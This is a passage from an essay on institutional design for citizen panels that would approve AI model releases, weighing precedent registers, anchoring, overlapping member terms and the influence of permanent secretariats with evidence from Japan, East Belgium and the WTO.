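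The reply concerns the person on trial. The parents in the 2014 case faced five more years in prison than the prosecutor wanted, and might have faced fewer before a different six citizens. When appeal courts change a sentence, they usually shorten it, so consistency has mostly protected defendants. Yoshimitsu Gōda, a judge, also defends the existing sentencing framework as the product of countless cases and thinks discarding it would be foolish.

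Gōda's argument is strong for Japan, which had decades of sentences to draw on, but weaker for a new release scheme. The scheme's first few panels would have no precedents, and their members would be no wiser than later ones. If every later panel started from those first decisions and a reviewer corrected any departure, the views of the first few hundred citizens could set the standard for years. The fairness argument is also weaker for developers, because a company waiting for approval loses money, while a prisoner loses years of freedom. Developers still deserve similar treatment, but a scheme can accept more variation among them than a criminal court should.

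### Before or after a first vote

Both the content and the appearance of a record of past decisions can influence people. Psychologists call the influence of a number people have just seen "anchoring". Watamura, Wakebe and Saeki (2014), in *Experimental verification of the anchoring effect of a punishment reference histogram*, played a recording of a murder trial to 80 students. About half saw a bar chart of past sentences with a peak at five to ten years, which was short for the crime, and the rest saw a chart without that peak. Students who saw the peak chose significantly shorter sentences. In a second experiment, the chart had more influence than a table of the same figures, which suggests the students responded partly to the picture.

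Anchoring can make decisions more accurate as well as more alike, depending on how good the register of past decisions is. Suppose release panels must decide how many months a developer should wait before offering a model to the public, and the best answer is six. Without the register, panels choose six months on average, with a standard deviation of four. If the register's average is two months and every panel moves halfway towards it, the average wait becomes four months and the standard deviation falls to two. The typical error (the root mean square, or the square root of the sum of the variance and the squared bias) still falls from 4 months to about 2.8, because the variance falls from 16 to 4 while the squared bias rises only from 0 to 4. But if the register's average were 14 months, the typical error would rise to about 4.5. The panels would agree equally well in both cases, so their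 agreement alone would not show whether the register had made their decisions more accurate.

The record of past decisions might influence members less if they vote before seeing it. Saeki and Watamura tested this with a mock trial on video. About half of the participants proposed a sentence before seeing a graph of past sentences, and the others proposed one only afterwards. Two of the results depended on whether the analysis included inattentive participants, meaning those who admitted to not concentrating or had skipped several pages. One difference between the groups was statistically significant only when the inattentive participants were left out. Among those who answered first, the change after seeing the graph was significant only when the inattentive participants were included. The participants also did not deliberate, so the experiment provides little guidance on which order is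 better for a panel.

A private first vote is still worthwhile because it records what members thought before the register could influence them. If successive panels' first votes on similar dossiers move steadily in one direction, public values may be changing, and if the final votes stay the same, the register may be hiding that change. Later panels could also see earlier panels' first votes, which are better evidence of independent opinion than a run of final decisions in which panels copied one another.

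Members would learn at the start which questions and factors matter, as the Japanese Supreme Court wanted, but not how earlier panels decided. After hearing the evidence, they would vote secretly. They would then see the past cases, discuss them and vote again. But their first answers about amounts, such as months of delay, may be erratic when they have nothing to compare them with. Organisers could limit the first vote to yes-or-no questions. They could also reverse the order in some repeat-case audits to see whether the order affects the disagreement rate.

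### A range or a few cases

Japanese courts can use graphs because they have plenty of cases. Courts with citizens handled 839 cases in 2022, according to Yanase, though these were only 1.4% of district court criminal trials. A release scheme might decide 12 cases a year, less than one for each of the 16 possible combinations of four yes-or-no factors. A chart of three releases would make them seem more authoritative than they are.

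A graph of sentences also shows only the results, although the 2015 decisions directed courts to learn how much each factor had mattered and why. For a release decision, panels would learn more from two to four past cases with their written reasons, including at least one approval and one refusal if the register has both. Using a single case is risky because its details can dominate the discussion. For example, members who read only about a famous model that caused a disaster after approval may refuse anything that resembles it.

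For numerical conditions, such as a delay or a limit on users, a range is more useful. The register should present it as a plain table of every relevant case, because panel members may favor the peak of a chart for no good reason. Panels may agree less when they use a table, but any agreement is more likely to be based on the cases themselves.

Whoever sets the search terms can change which past decisions the panel sees. A search for models with strong hacking ability might return mostly refusals, while adding "users can reach it only through the developer's service" might return mostly approvals. In Japan, judges and citizens are supposed to choose the terms together. A release scheme should fix the main search in advance, using the factors that two people have already coded, and let panel members ask for other searches. The panel's reasons should list every search it saw, including those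 that found nothing.

### Who reviews a departure

In Japan, only professional judges review the decisions of mixed courts, in which citizens sit with judges. In 2012 the Supreme Court told these reviewing judges to be cautious about overturning findings of fact. In that case, a traveller had arrived at Narita airport with about a kilogram of methamphetamine hidden in chocolate boxes, and a mixed court had acquitted him because it was not sure that he knew about the drug. The High Court convicted him. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the High Court had not shown concretely how the acquittal violated logic or common experience.

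But the Supreme Court later upheld the reversal of acquittals in three other smuggling cases. Inouye finds it unclear how these decisions fit together, because the court did not specify which rules of logic or experience were involved. Appeal courts even became slightly more willing to overturn findings of fact. Johnson and Vanoverbeke cite figures showing that, by the end of 2018, appeal courts had reversed 10 of 99 acquittals but only 17 of 11,429 convictions. The gap does not prove bias, since prosecutors and defendants do not appeal equally often and convictions may rest on stronger evidence. Still, reviewers who are told to defer to citizens may not do so. A release scheme should publish how often its reviewers overturn approvals and refusals, and why.

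Judges would be good at checking whether a panel gave concrete reasons for departing from a past decision, but they have no special authority on whether a benefit justifies a risk. Technical experts could check a claim that new tests had undermined an earlier finding. If they also reviewed value judgements, they would take over the part of the decision that the scheme gives to citizens.

A larger citizen panel has a better claim to decide those questions, but its members would share influences, which would limit how much the extra members add. Vergne's meta-jury has a similar weakness because it is also a single group. Three separate panels, already suggested for replacing a disputed precedent, would be more reliable. The scheme should use them only when the dispute is about values and the result matters to other applicants.

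Most departures would not need that. The outside reviewer who checks the written reasons before the members go home can also point out a departure from precedent and ask for the grounds. If the panel says the evidence has changed, specialists can check the claim within days. If it gives no concrete grounds, its members can reconsider while they are still together. The reviewer should not have the power that Japan's appeal courts had to substitute another decision.

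Review should also start automatically. In Japan, both the defendant and the prosecutor can appeal, but a release scheme may have nobody in the prosecutor's role, and a developer has no reason to appeal an unexpectedly generous approval. If a panel allows a developer to publish a model's weights despite a precedent for refusal, the approval should not take effect until the review is over. Refusals that depart from precedent can take effect immediately, as can approvals for models the developer can withdraw, because later panels can still correct them.

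## Overlapping the terms of members

New members can read in the register what an earlier panel decided and why. People who sat on that panel also remember things that nobody wrote down, such as an expert who could not answer a simple question or an argument that seemed strong in writing but failed in discussion. Replacing only part of the panel at a time keeps some of these people. Permanent staff could supply the same memory, but they are not randomly selected. Members who stay also vote again, which makes successive panels agree more often even if no one changes their mind.

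### How much agreement returning members produce

Suppose a panel has 24 seats, and before each new round of releases, eight newly drawn citizens replace the eight longest-serving members. Successive panels then share 16 members, panels two rounds apart share eight, and panels three rounds apart share none. Suppose also that the public is evenly split on some question, that members vote independently, and that returning members keep their views.

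Whether two panels agree depends on their margins, meaning votes for approval minus votes for refusal. The shared members add the same amount to both margins, and the other members add unrelated amounts. The correlation ρ between the two margins therefore equals the share of members in common. (Here ρ compares two panels, not two members of one panel.) If the panels are reasonably large, the margins roughly follow a joint normal distribution, and the chance that they fall on opposite sides of zero is

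arccos ρ / π

We can see why by representing chance as an arrow pointing in a random direction on a flat surface. One panel approves if the arrow points into a certain half of the surface, and the other approves if it points into a half rotated from the first by an angle θ, where cos θ = ρ. The panels disagree only when the arrow points into one of the two wedges that only one half covers. Each wedge has angle θ, so the probability of disagreement is 2θ/2π = θ/π.

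For successive panels, ρ is 2/3 and the disagreement rate is 27%. The rate rises to 39% for panels two rounds apart and 50% for panels with no members in common. An exact count for panels of 24 members, treating a tie as a refusal, gives 26%, 38% and 49%.

Overlapping terms make it harder for a developer to win approval by resubmitting the same system to successive panels. If the public is evenly split and a developer brings an unchanged system to three unrelated panels in turn, there is an 88% chance that at least one will approve it. If only a third of the members change each time, the chance falls to 73%.

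The benefit of overlap is gone after three rounds, so it doesn't help keep decisions consistent between two developers who apply several years apart. Overlap also doesn't make any single panel more typical of the public. If the lottery picks eight unusually worried people, they will affect three panels instead of one. Overlap adds little where the public leans clearly one way, because unrelated panels would mostly agree anyway.

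Assuming that members vote independently overstates the benefit of overlapping terms, as it overstated the benefit of large panels. With the correlation of 0.05 used earlier for influences shared within a panel, the variance of the margin is 2.15 times as large (1 + 23 × 0.05). The extra variation changes from round to round because each panel has a new discussion, even when some members return. The correlation between successive panels therefore drops from 0.67 to about 0.29 (0.67 × 0.95 / 2.15), and they disagree about 40% of the time instead of 27%.

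### A norm that outlived the people who began it

The calculation also assumes that returning members don't influence new ones. In 1961 the psychologists Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell published an experiment on this kind of influence. They used an illusion in which a fixed point of light in a dark room seems to move. People judging alone typically said it moved about four inches. When Jacobs and Campbell put participants in small groups with confederates who had been told to report 15 or 16 inches, the participants' estimates rose.

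After each set of judgements, the experimenters replaced one person with a newcomer, starting with the confederates. Soon the groups consisted entirely of people giving their honest impressions, yet they kept reporting too much movement and passing that norm on to newcomers. The exaggeration shrank gradually, but traces of it lasted for four or five replacements after the last confederate left.

Jacobs and Campbell concluded that social influence alone could not keep an arbitrary tradition going, because each newcomer pulled the group back towards what people naturally see. In a later experiment by Karl Weick and David Gilfillan, groups passed on an effective strategy for solving a task but soon abandoned a more complicated alternative. This is fairly good news for overlapping panels, since it suggests that useful habits last longer than pointless ones. However, every newcomer in the 1961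 experiment could look at the light for themselves. New panel members can't directly observe whether a model's benefits justify its risk, so there may be much less to pull a panel back from a bad habit.

A simple model shows how long such a habit could last on a panel of 24. Suppose the members of the first panel all want developers to wait ten months longer than newly drawn citizens would choose on their own. Each newcomer adopts a position halfway between their own view and the average of the 16 returning members, and then keeps it. After three rounds, nobody from the first panel is left, but the panel still asks for an average of 3.6 extra months. After six rounds, it asks for one extra month. If newcomers instead move three-quarters of the way toward the returning members' average, the panel still asks for 3.7 extra months after six rounds.

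The halfway figure is invented, and real panels might behave differently. But the model shows that overlapping panels may agree simply because their members have learned the same habit.

### East Belgium's Citizens' Council

The German-speaking part of Belgium, a region of about 77,000 people, has used overlapping terms since 2019. Niessen and Reuchamps, who helped design the system, describe it in *Designing a Permanent Deliberative Citizens' Assembly* (2019). A new assembly of 25 to 50 citizens, chosen by lot, considers each topic and writes recommendations for the regional parliament. A Citizens' Council of 24 people, drawn by lot from former assembly members, chooses the topics, words the questions and follows up on the recommendations.

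The council does not approve or refuse anything, and parliament can reject an assembly's recommendation if it gives reasons. Its experience is therefore better evidence of how citizens learn from one another than of whether overlap makes decisions consistent.

The council's rules limit how much power any member can gather. The council tries to reach consensus, and if it can't, a decision needs the support of two-thirds of those present. The president, who prepares and chairs meetings, serves for at most six months, and men and women alternate in the post.

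The original decree gave council members 18-month terms and replaced eight of them every six months. Parliament has since amended the decree, and Pesch reports for the public broadcaster BRF that council terms are now tied to the assemblies. Mehr Demokratie's *When sortition becomes an institution* explains that the eight longest-serving members now leave after each assembly and eight new ones join. With about one assembly a year, a full term should last around three years, twice as long as before.

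A new body has no former members to recruit and no obvious order in which people should leave. The first council had six members appointed by political parties, six from a citizens' panel held in 2017 and 12 drawn from the general population. Eight were to leave after each of the first three assemblies, starting with the party appointees. A release scheme could begin with 24 randomly selected citizens and use a second lottery to assign eight of them to serve for one round, eight for two and eight for three.

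#### What researchers have found

*The Ostbelgien Model* (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, 2025) reviews the first five years of the system, which the team has followed since it began. It reports that members took time to circulate properly through the council, partly because the pandemic made attendance difficult, and that deliberative norms are slowly taking root there. The slow growth of these norms fits the idea that experienced members teach new ones, but improvements among the staff and facilitators could also explain it.

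Organisers in the wider system have learned from its mistakes. Early assemblies often recommended things that already existed or were too vague to turn into law. Gebauer, Sautter and colleagues, in *Agenda-setting and Monitoring Citizens’ Assemblies*, used the official responses to the first two assemblies to count how many recommendations already existed in some form, and found nine of 44. Organisers later encouraged citizens to explain their reasons more fully, so that politicians could use the idea behind a recommendation even if the wording didn't work. Someone who had served in an earlier round could give that advice, but so could an official who remembered that round.

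No evaluation appears to have measured how experienced council members influence new ones. *What about elite manipulation in deliberative mini-publics?* (Junius, 2025) provides the closest evidence, from interviews with 17 people involved in the system, including four council members. One member said the new setting could feel overwhelming and that making important decisions in it did not come naturally. The council recruits from past assemblies, so serving on an assembly evidently doesn't prepare everyone for the council. Members also said they often followed the permanent staff, which suggests that overlapping terms had not given the citizens enough knowledge to manage without them.

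Velghe and colleagues also warn that, under formal procedures, citizens may believe they must stay strictly within fixed boundaries. New members of a release panel could make the same mistake about customs. If returning members have always asked for a three-month test, a newcomer may assume the rules require one.

East Belgium's assemblies can still differ from one another, because each has new members. Carnegie UK's *Deliberative Case Study The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) reports that an assembly proposed a partial ban on smartphones in schools in 2022 and that a later group argued for a total ban, which took effect in 2025. New evidence, a change in public opinion or chance differences in who was selected could each explain the difference.

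A release scheme could copy this division of labour. The citizens who adopt the list of questions and factors could serve overlapping terms, because they would benefit from knowing how earlier wording caused trouble. Entirely new panels could then decide the releases. This would carry over some experience without letting anyone vote on successive releases, but it would lose the extra agreement calculated above.

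### Grand juries and Guerrero's legislatures

California's civil grand juries, which investigate local government and publish reports, use a simpler kind of overlap. Most have 19 members who serve for a year. A judge may keep up to ten of them for a second year if they agree, but can't keep the same person on twice. If ten stay, successive juries share 53% of their members. By the formula, they would disagree on an evenly split question 32% of the time, and juries two years apart would disagree half the time.

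These juries are only a loose parallel, since they investigate instead of approving products, and judges often screen the candidates before the lottery. Judges can also choose who stays, so a judge could keep the jurors who caused the least trouble, and those jurors would then introduce the newcomers to the work. To avoid this, a release scheme should pick returning members by lot.

In *Against Elections* (2014), the philosopher Alexander Guerrero proposes replacing a general parliament with many legislatures, each made up of 300 randomly chosen citizens and making binding decisions on a single subject such as agriculture or health. Members would serve overlapping three-year terms, with a third of them leaving each year. For these legislatures, the formula gives the same 27% and 39% as for a panel of 24, because it depends on the share of members who change, not their number.

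Members under Guerrero's proposal would spend all three years on one subject, so what they learned in the first year would help in the third. Experience would be less useful on a release panel that judged a hacking tool in one round and a medical assistant in the next. A scheme with enough applications could run separate panels for different kinds of risk, but with a dozen releases a year, each panel would have very little to do.

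### The case for moving people on quickly

Owen and Smith (2018), in *Sortition, Rotation and Mandate*, argue that a lottery protects a public body from powerful interests only if its members also change quickly. They were responding to a proposal by John Gastil and Erik Olin Wright for a chamber of parliament chosen by lot. Its members would serve five years, or two with the option of renewal, and part of the chamber would change each year. Members who stayed could keep their places on committees.

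Owen and Smith expect power in such a chamber to collect around a few senior members. Lobbyists would soon learn who they were. A citizen chosen by lot faces lobbyists without the party that watches an elected politician for misconduct and imposes some discipline. Members who stay for years may also form factions and vote with their allies instead of listening to the arguments.

Ancient Athens, the main historical example, replaced members much faster. Its Council of 500 served for a year, groups of 50 took turns handling the main business for a tenth of the year each, and a new chairman took over every day. For its courts, the city drew 6,000 citizens each year and then used further lotteries to assign jurors to courtrooms. Each court sat for one day, so anyone who wanted to bribe a jury had very little time to find out who was on it.

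Overlapping the terms of panel members would give a briber much more time. When a third of a 24-member panel changes, 16 members of the next panel are in place before the lottery. Approval needs only 13 votes, so a developer could in principle bribe a majority before the organisers draw any new names.

Owen and Smith also want bodies chosen by lot to have a limited mandate, and argue that one body should not both set the agenda and judge the proposals on it. Members compete to get their favourite subjects onto an agenda, which encourages them to trade support, and those who lose may take little interest in what follows. A release panel largely avoids this because developers' applications set its agenda. But the problem would recur if long-serving members could also rewrite the list of factors, since they could adjust it to suit the decisions they expected to make.

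Their alternative is a pool of at least 6,000 citizens who train together and serve for one or two years. Lotteries would assign 150 to 300 of them to each issue, and anyone who had just served would sit out the next session. Successive groups would have no members in common, but everyone would start with the same training. That pool would be too large for AI releases, since a scheme with 12 decisions a year and panels of 101 has only 1,212 places to fill. In *Should a Citizens' Assembly Complement the European Parliament?*, a volume edited by Bauböck and Nicolaidis (2025), Smith and Owen again call for rotation and a larger membership, for a European assembly. Another contributor, Jelena Džankić, asks what drawbacks rotation would have.

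#### Replies from critics of short terms

Some political theorists think that short service makes corruption easier. As Junius summarises their argument, the public hardly notices people who serve briefly, and members who can't stand for re-election have little reason to resist pressure. Junius also cites research on American state legislatures, where shorter term limits shifted power from legislators to organised interest groups.

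The American evidence may not apply directly to citizens on a panel, because it concerns elected politicians, who need campaign money and deal with lobbyists throughout their careers. But beginners in any institution depend on people who know the subject better, and on a release panel those people could be the developer's experts. Owen and Smith's pool would help only if its training taught members how to question experts as well as what the rules are.

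Longer terms do not restore accountability, because a citizen who serves for three years still never faces the voters. They may also weaken a protection against corruption that lotteries provide. One assembly member whom Junius interviewed thought that the others would balance out a few corrupt participants, since everyone had an equal say. That is less likely if newcomers defer to longer-serving members whom a lobbyist has had time to win over.

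### Choosing the terms

The table shows how different replacement rates affect a panel of 24 on an evenly split question, again assuming that members vote independently and don't change their views.

| Members replaced each round | Rounds each member serves | Disagreement with the next panel | Disagreement two rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 12 | 2 | 33% | 50% |
| 8 | 3 | 27% | 39% |
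| 6 | 4 | 23% | 33% |
| 4 | 6 | 19% | 27% |
| 2 | 12 | 13% | 19% |

Lengthening members' terms has quickly diminishing returns. Having members serve two rounds instead of one reduces disagreement between successive panels by 17 percentage points, but a third round reduces it by only six more. Reducing disagreement from 27% to 13% requires members to serve four times as long.

Replacing half of the panel each time is therefore a sensible starting point. Approval takes 13 votes, so the 12 returning members, or anyone who has captured them, cannot approve a release without a newcomer's vote. They could still block one if a tie counts as a refusal. Over longer periods, as members leave, precedent and the register would have to keep panels consistent.

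#### Length of service

The length of a round matters as much as the number of rounds. If a panel judges four releases in four months, two rounds take eight months, which many people with jobs or children could not manage. In 2019, East Belgium invited 1,000 residents to join its first council, and 115 accepted. Ten of the 20 members of the 2017 panel were willing to serve again. At similar rates, a release scheme that asked for volunteers to stay on would draw its returning members from only about 6% of the people invited.

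Members who volunteer to stay on may differ from the rest of the panel. In East Belgium, Junius found that many assembly members were too tired to go on to the meetings with parliament, and that those who did were mostly older, highly educated men. Organizers should therefore state the full length of service in the first invitation and apply quotas to each incoming group. The returning half of the panel will then be roughly as varied as the new half. Some members will still drop out, and each replacement should serve only the rest of the departing member's term.

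#### Voting or only briefing

Former members could instead return to answer questions without voting. Successive panels would then again disagree half the time on an evenly split question, unless the former members persuaded their successors. But the new panel could still ask former members about the earlier discussion, and no voting member would have more experience than another.

This arrangement would be most useful when a panel is considering departing from a precedent. Members who made the earlier decision have an interest in defending it, so they should explain it and leave the vote to others. The organisers could draw four former members by lot, two from the majority and two from the minority, and let the panel question them with the written reasons at hand. If three new panels are reviewing a disputed precedent, nobody who voted on it should sit on any of them, because their votes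 would make the review less independent.

#### Who speaks first

When returning members vote, organisers can limit how much they lead the discussion by spreading returning members evenly among the small tables, letting newcomers speak first, and barring returning members from chairing. Returning members should also keep quiet about past decisions until after the private first vote.

The rule about speaking order may have only a small effect. The large trial of academic peer review mentioned earlier found no evidence that whoever opened the discussion influenced the outcome. But those reviewers were all experts, and new panel members may defer more readily to someone who has served before.

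Organisers can measure this deference by comparing the secret votes before and after discussion. If newcomers regularly move towards the returning members' original position, and returning members rarely move towards theirs, newcomers are deferring to experience. That could be justified, because returning members may know more. To test this, organisers could give the same dossiers, some containing a known error, to both mixed panels and entirely new ones, and see which panels notice the error.

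## How a permanent secretariat can become the decision-maker

Even with overlapping terms, every member of a release panel leaves after a few rounds, while the secretariat stays. Its staff remember earlier dossiers and hearings, so they can find the relevant past decision and warn a panel that two of its answers conflict. Keeping decisions consistent requires people who can do this. But staff who know the history, choose what the panel reads and write up its reasons may end up making the decision themselves.

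The best evidence comes from the World Trade Organization (WTO), which hears governments' complaints that other governments have broken trade rules. Three people, often current or former trade diplomats, form a new panel for each dispute, and permanent staff serve all the panels. Until late 2019, governments could appeal to an Appellate Body, whose members served four-year terms, but it stopped working after the United States blocked new appointments. Trade panellists know far more about their subject than randomly selected citizens would know about AI, but like members of a release panel, they come together for one case and rely on staff who have seen all the others.

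### Why governments gave trade panels lawyers

Before the 1980s, trade panels had no staff lawyers. Pauwelyn and Pelc's *WTO Rulings and the Veil of Anonymity* traces the change to a 1981 ruling on Spain's treatment of imported soybean oil, in which a panel made plain legal mistakes. Spain won the case but worried about the ruling's effect on later ones, and the member governments jointly rejected the ruling. The next year, they assigned the permanent staff to help panels with the law. They could have appointed professional judges instead, but they preferred panellists who understood governments' interests and relied on the lawyers to prevent mistakes.

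Some newer trade agreements provide no such staff, and panellists have complained. Claussen reports in *Old & New Dispute Secretariats* that two panellists in a dispute between the European Union and South Korea had to invent their support system "from scratch". In a dispute between the United States and Guatemala, the panel found that the Guatemalan government office managing the case had contributed to delays and discrepancies.

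Staff can also stop panels from contradicting each other. In 2005 one WTO panel's report repeated, almost word for word and without a reference, findings that another panel had published two weeks earlier. The later panel had probably drafted its report before the earlier one came out. Pauwelyn and Pelc infer in *Who Guards the “Guardians of the System”?* that staff most likely aligned the two. The governments involved got consistent rulings, but they could not tell whether the later panel had reached the same view itself or had accepted the staff's text.

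### Where staff can steer a decision

Staff may influence which cases a panel hears. WTO staff have little say in this because governments bring the disputes, but Claussen notes that the secretariats of the Permanent Court of Arbitration and the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes screen cases. A release secretariat would have a similar power if it decided which model updates were large enough to need a panel. It could also choose which of two related applications a panel hears first, which would affect the earlier decisions that later panels work from.

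The choice of experts matters because panel members can rarely check technical advice. In a dispute over Australia's plain packaging for tobacco, a WTO panel criticised the complaining countries' evidence in a technical appendix of over 150 pages. Australia had not raised those objections, and the panel gave the complainants no chance to answer them. The Appellate Body ruled that this was unfair. Honduras, one of the complainants, said the panel had relied on a "ghost expert", apparently a WTO staff member. A release secretariat could have as much influence by choosing a witness who thinks filters usually hold rather than one who thinks they usually fail.

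WTO staff also write a confidential "issues paper", which panellists receive before they first meet to discuss the case. It summarises the facts and arguments, identifies the questions to decide and lists the rules and past rulings that the staff consider relevant. The governments in the dispute never see it. A release scheme could likewise have the same few staff write the dossier, frame the options and select the precedents. They could sway a decision without writing anything false. For example, if two past approvals and two past refusals were relevant, they could describe the approvals in full and mention the refusals only in a footnote. They could also offer three versions of approval, each with a different condition, and only one option to refuse.

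During the case, WTO staff draft questions for panellists to ask the parties. They attend the private deliberations and normally open them by presenting the issues paper. They also usually write the first draft of the ruling. The WTO's guidance gives panellists three to five days to review drafts and does not list writing among the panellists' tasks. Spanish court clerks who help jurors write their reasons have a similar but smaller influence.

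Whoever drafts the reasons can also affect later cases. In the earlier example, the Kestrel panel cited the model's safeguards but not the developer's ability to withdraw it, so the reason model required a later panel to approve Wren. If the Kestrel panel had relied on both and a staff member had cut the second to shorten the text, that edit would have decided the Wren case.

Even a weak influence can change many results. Suppose the dossier and the choice of experts raise support for approval from 50% to 55%, or by about five people on a panel of 101. If members vote independently, the chance of approval rises from 50% to 84%. Panels that read the same slanted dossier would also disagree with each other less often, so a scheme can look more consistent because its staff have started to influence the results.

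### Why new members depend on staff

WTO panellists have little time for each case. Under the official guidance, each is expected to work 34.5 days on a case, although a case lasts 454 days on average. Many have other jobs and fly to Geneva only for hearings, while the secretariat staff work on disputes full-time. The staff also propose panellists to the governments in a dispute and approve claims for extra days of paid work. A panellist who hopes for more work therefore has a reason not to upset the staff.

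The Appellate Body's history suggests that staff can gain influence without any change in the rules. When it began in 1995, members and staff were new to the job. According to Pauwelyn and Pelc, the members did most of the drafting, and the staff sat behind them during deliberations. Members worked under constant time pressure and eventually left, while the staff stayed and gained experience. The staff took over the drafting and moved to seats at the main table.

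Reliance on precedent adds to this advantage. Thomas Graham, a former chair of the Appellate Body, said it "empowered those who best knew the past, such as staffs." The permanent staff of the WTO's three legal divisions grew from 37 at the end of 1999 to 90 in 2018, although the number of new disputes a year stayed fairly stable. More complex disputes may explain part of the growth, but longer rulings that cite more precedents also create work for the people who know those precedents.

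A release scheme that made 12 decisions a year would have 60 in its register after five years. Its staff would know most of them, while a new panel would know none. The register and the rules of precedent make panels more consistent but also more dependent on whoever knows the register best. Citizens would also have more trouble judging the technical evidence than trade diplomats have with trade law. But they would be more independent in one respect, because people chosen by lottery for a single panel do not need to please the staff to get another appointment.

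### Whose style the rulings show

Pauwelyn and Pelc used two methods to find out who writes the rulings of WTO panels. They studied disputes from 1995 to 2005 because the WTO stopped naming the staff who worked on each dispute after that. They analyzed only the legal reasoning in each ruling, not the facts or the parties' arguments.

Pauwelyn and Pelc first compared the rulings in pairs, more than 5,000 in all. They measured similarity with the Jaccard coefficient, which divides what two texts share by everything that appears in either. For example, if two texts contain 1,000 different words between them and share 50, they score 0.05. Pauwelyn and Pelc then tested whether rulings were more alike when they had a panellist or a staff member in common.

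A shared staff member had about three times as much effect as a shared panellist. Rulings on the same subject tend to resemble each other whoever writes them, so this comparison could be misleading if the same lawyers handled every dispute about, say, food safety. When Pauwelyn and Pelc controlled for subject, the effect of shared staff remained clear, while the effect of shared panellists was too small to distinguish from chance. The staff effect was still modest. Their estimates imply that two rulings on different subjects score about 0.047, which rises to 0.048 with a shared panellist and 0.067 with a shared staff member.

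The second method compared the rulings with academic articles that panellists and staff had published under their own names. There were enough articles to do this for 23 disputes. Pauwelyn and Pelc removed trade terms so that the results would depend on writing style, then used a program that scores how consistently a ruling resembles one candidate's writing more than the others'. They ran it separately on single words, word pairs, three-character strings and four-character strings. The four runs produced 69 clear attributions, 62 of them (90%) to staff. Each run covered the same 23 disputes, so the 69 attributions do not represent 69 separate rulings.

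In 1,248 tests on people who had not worked on the dispute in question, the program wrongly identified the person as an author 1.4% of the time. The 23 disputes are not a random sample, because the panel's chair and the lead staff lawyer both had to have published articles. But panellists who publish are probably more willing than others to draft their own rulings, so the sample may understate how much the staff wrote.

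#### The most important disputes

Staff influenced the text most in the most important disputes. The table gives the correlation between features of a dispute and the highest authorship score for anyone in each group. A positive number means the score tended to be higher in disputes with more of that feature.

| Feature of the dispute | Staff score | Panellist score |
|---|---|---|
| Another government declared an interest in the trade system as a whole | 0.40 | −0.52 |
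| Number of legal claims | 0.32 | −0.18 |
| Number of other governments taking part | 0.26 | −0.15 |
| How often later rulings cited it | 0.15 | −0.16 |

These figures come from a small sample, and Pauwelyn and Pelc do not claim that staff involvement made a ruling influential. A complicated dispute may need more help from staff and also attract more citations later. Either way, if citizens' panels behaved similarly, members would contribute least to the reasons for decisions in the hardest cases, such as the first request to publish the weights of a very capable model.

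### What the critics reply

#### Style does not show who decided

Steinbach, in *Are the Fingerprints of WTO Staff on Panel Rulings a Problem?*, objects that the analysis measures only writing style, so it cannot show whose ideas a ruling contains or what panellists and staff said to each other. Even if panellists decided every point, told a lawyer what to write and corrected the draft, the program would still identify the lawyer as the author.

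Pauwelyn and Pelc rightly accept that staff who draft a ruling do not thereby decide the case, since panellists can give instructions and edit drafts, and must approve the final text. But they argue that in law the choice of words is often part of the decision, especially when later panels quote and follow those words. If a release panel votes before anyone drafts, its members could decide the outcome while the staff determine the reasons that guide the next panel.

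#### Governments wanted the staff to help

Marceau and Venkataraman (2022), in *Unmasking the Phantom of the Opera*, stress that the WTO's rules openly assign the Secretariat to assist panels on legal, historical and procedural matters. Marceau had worked on disputes as a member of the Secretariat. When the WTO was short of lawyers, the Secretariat recommended that several disputes go ahead without its staff, but each time the governments chose to wait.

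They also think Pauwelyn and Pelc exaggerate the staff's power over panellists. Staff only propose names, and the governments in a dispute can agree on a panel without them. Member governments set the panellists' fees. Staff must carry out a panel's instructions even when they disagree, and panellists contribute to their performance reviews.

Pauwelyn and Pelc agree that governments wanted staff to keep panels in check, but argue that nobody set up an effective check on the staff. In December 2019 the Appellate Body's chair called for the director of its staff to resign, accusing the director of guiding members towards the director's own views. The chair had no power to remove the director. Others defended the director, saying the director wanted only consistent rulings and a respected institution.

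The defence that governments consent to the arrangement is also weaker for a release scheme. Governments that use the WTO know roughly what its staff do, even if the public does not. A release panel's authority would depend on the public believing that citizens had made the decision, so an arrangement that only insiders understood could discredit the scheme once the public learned of it.

#### Consistency was the point

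In *Some Remarks on "Who writes the Rulings of the World Trade Organization?"*, Kuijper, a former director of the WTO's legal division, defends the pursuit of consistency as part of the staff's duty. He recalls worrying constantly that panels might seem to treat like cases differently. Permanent, anonymous civil servants also assist the highest courts in many European countries. Claussen finds that the secretariats of other international tribunals take part in deliberations and draft decisions. Steinbach says an assertive secretariat is desirable as long as panellists direct it.

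Kuijper thinks the real problem is that governments appoint part-time adjudicators, pay them poorly and sometimes choose people who are not good enough. The judges of those European courts are at least as able as their assistants and often more experienced, so the assistants do not dominate them. This is a reasonable answer for the WTO, which could hire better adjudicators, but a lottery scheme cannot select members for experience without giving up random selection.

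Kuijper also denies that staff simply repeat old rulings. WTO panels and the Appellate Body disagreed for years about "zeroing", a method of calculating whether a company is selling its exports unfairly cheaply. This shows that the system could tolerate disagreement, but not that panellists resisted their staff. Different divisions served the panels and the Appellate Body, so the disagreement may have been between two groups of staff lawyers.

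Staff who value consistency may also discourage useful disagreement. Fewer than 10% of Appellate Body rulings included a dissent, and Pauwelyn and Pelc suspect that its staff's preference for consensus was one reason. They also link the staff's role to longer rulings and stronger reliance on precedent, both of which the United States complained about. Marceau and Venkataraman reply that disputes became more complex and governments used more technical and legal expertise. Nobody has separated the staff's influence from these other causes. On a release panel, pressure to agree on a text could remove the minority warning that a later panel most needs.

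### Chairs and civil servants in Ireland

Ireland's citizens' assemblies are closer to a release panel than the WTO is, because their members are chosen by lottery. *Gatekeepers or Guardians?* (Saintraint, 2026) reports that a Constitutional Convention and then five assemblies have made recommendations on 18 topics in a little over a decade. The prime minister, the paper says, appoints a Chair, who moderates the proceedings, and a Secretary, who shares the leadership. The Chair and Secretary decide when to involve the members in higher-level decisions about how the assembly works.

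Politicians shape an assembly's agenda and membership before it meets. The Constitutional Convention had combined politicians with randomly selected citizens. Later, an independent member of parliament agreed to support a minority government only if abortion was put on the next assembly's agenda. Because abortion was on the agenda, those commissioning that assembly left politicians out.

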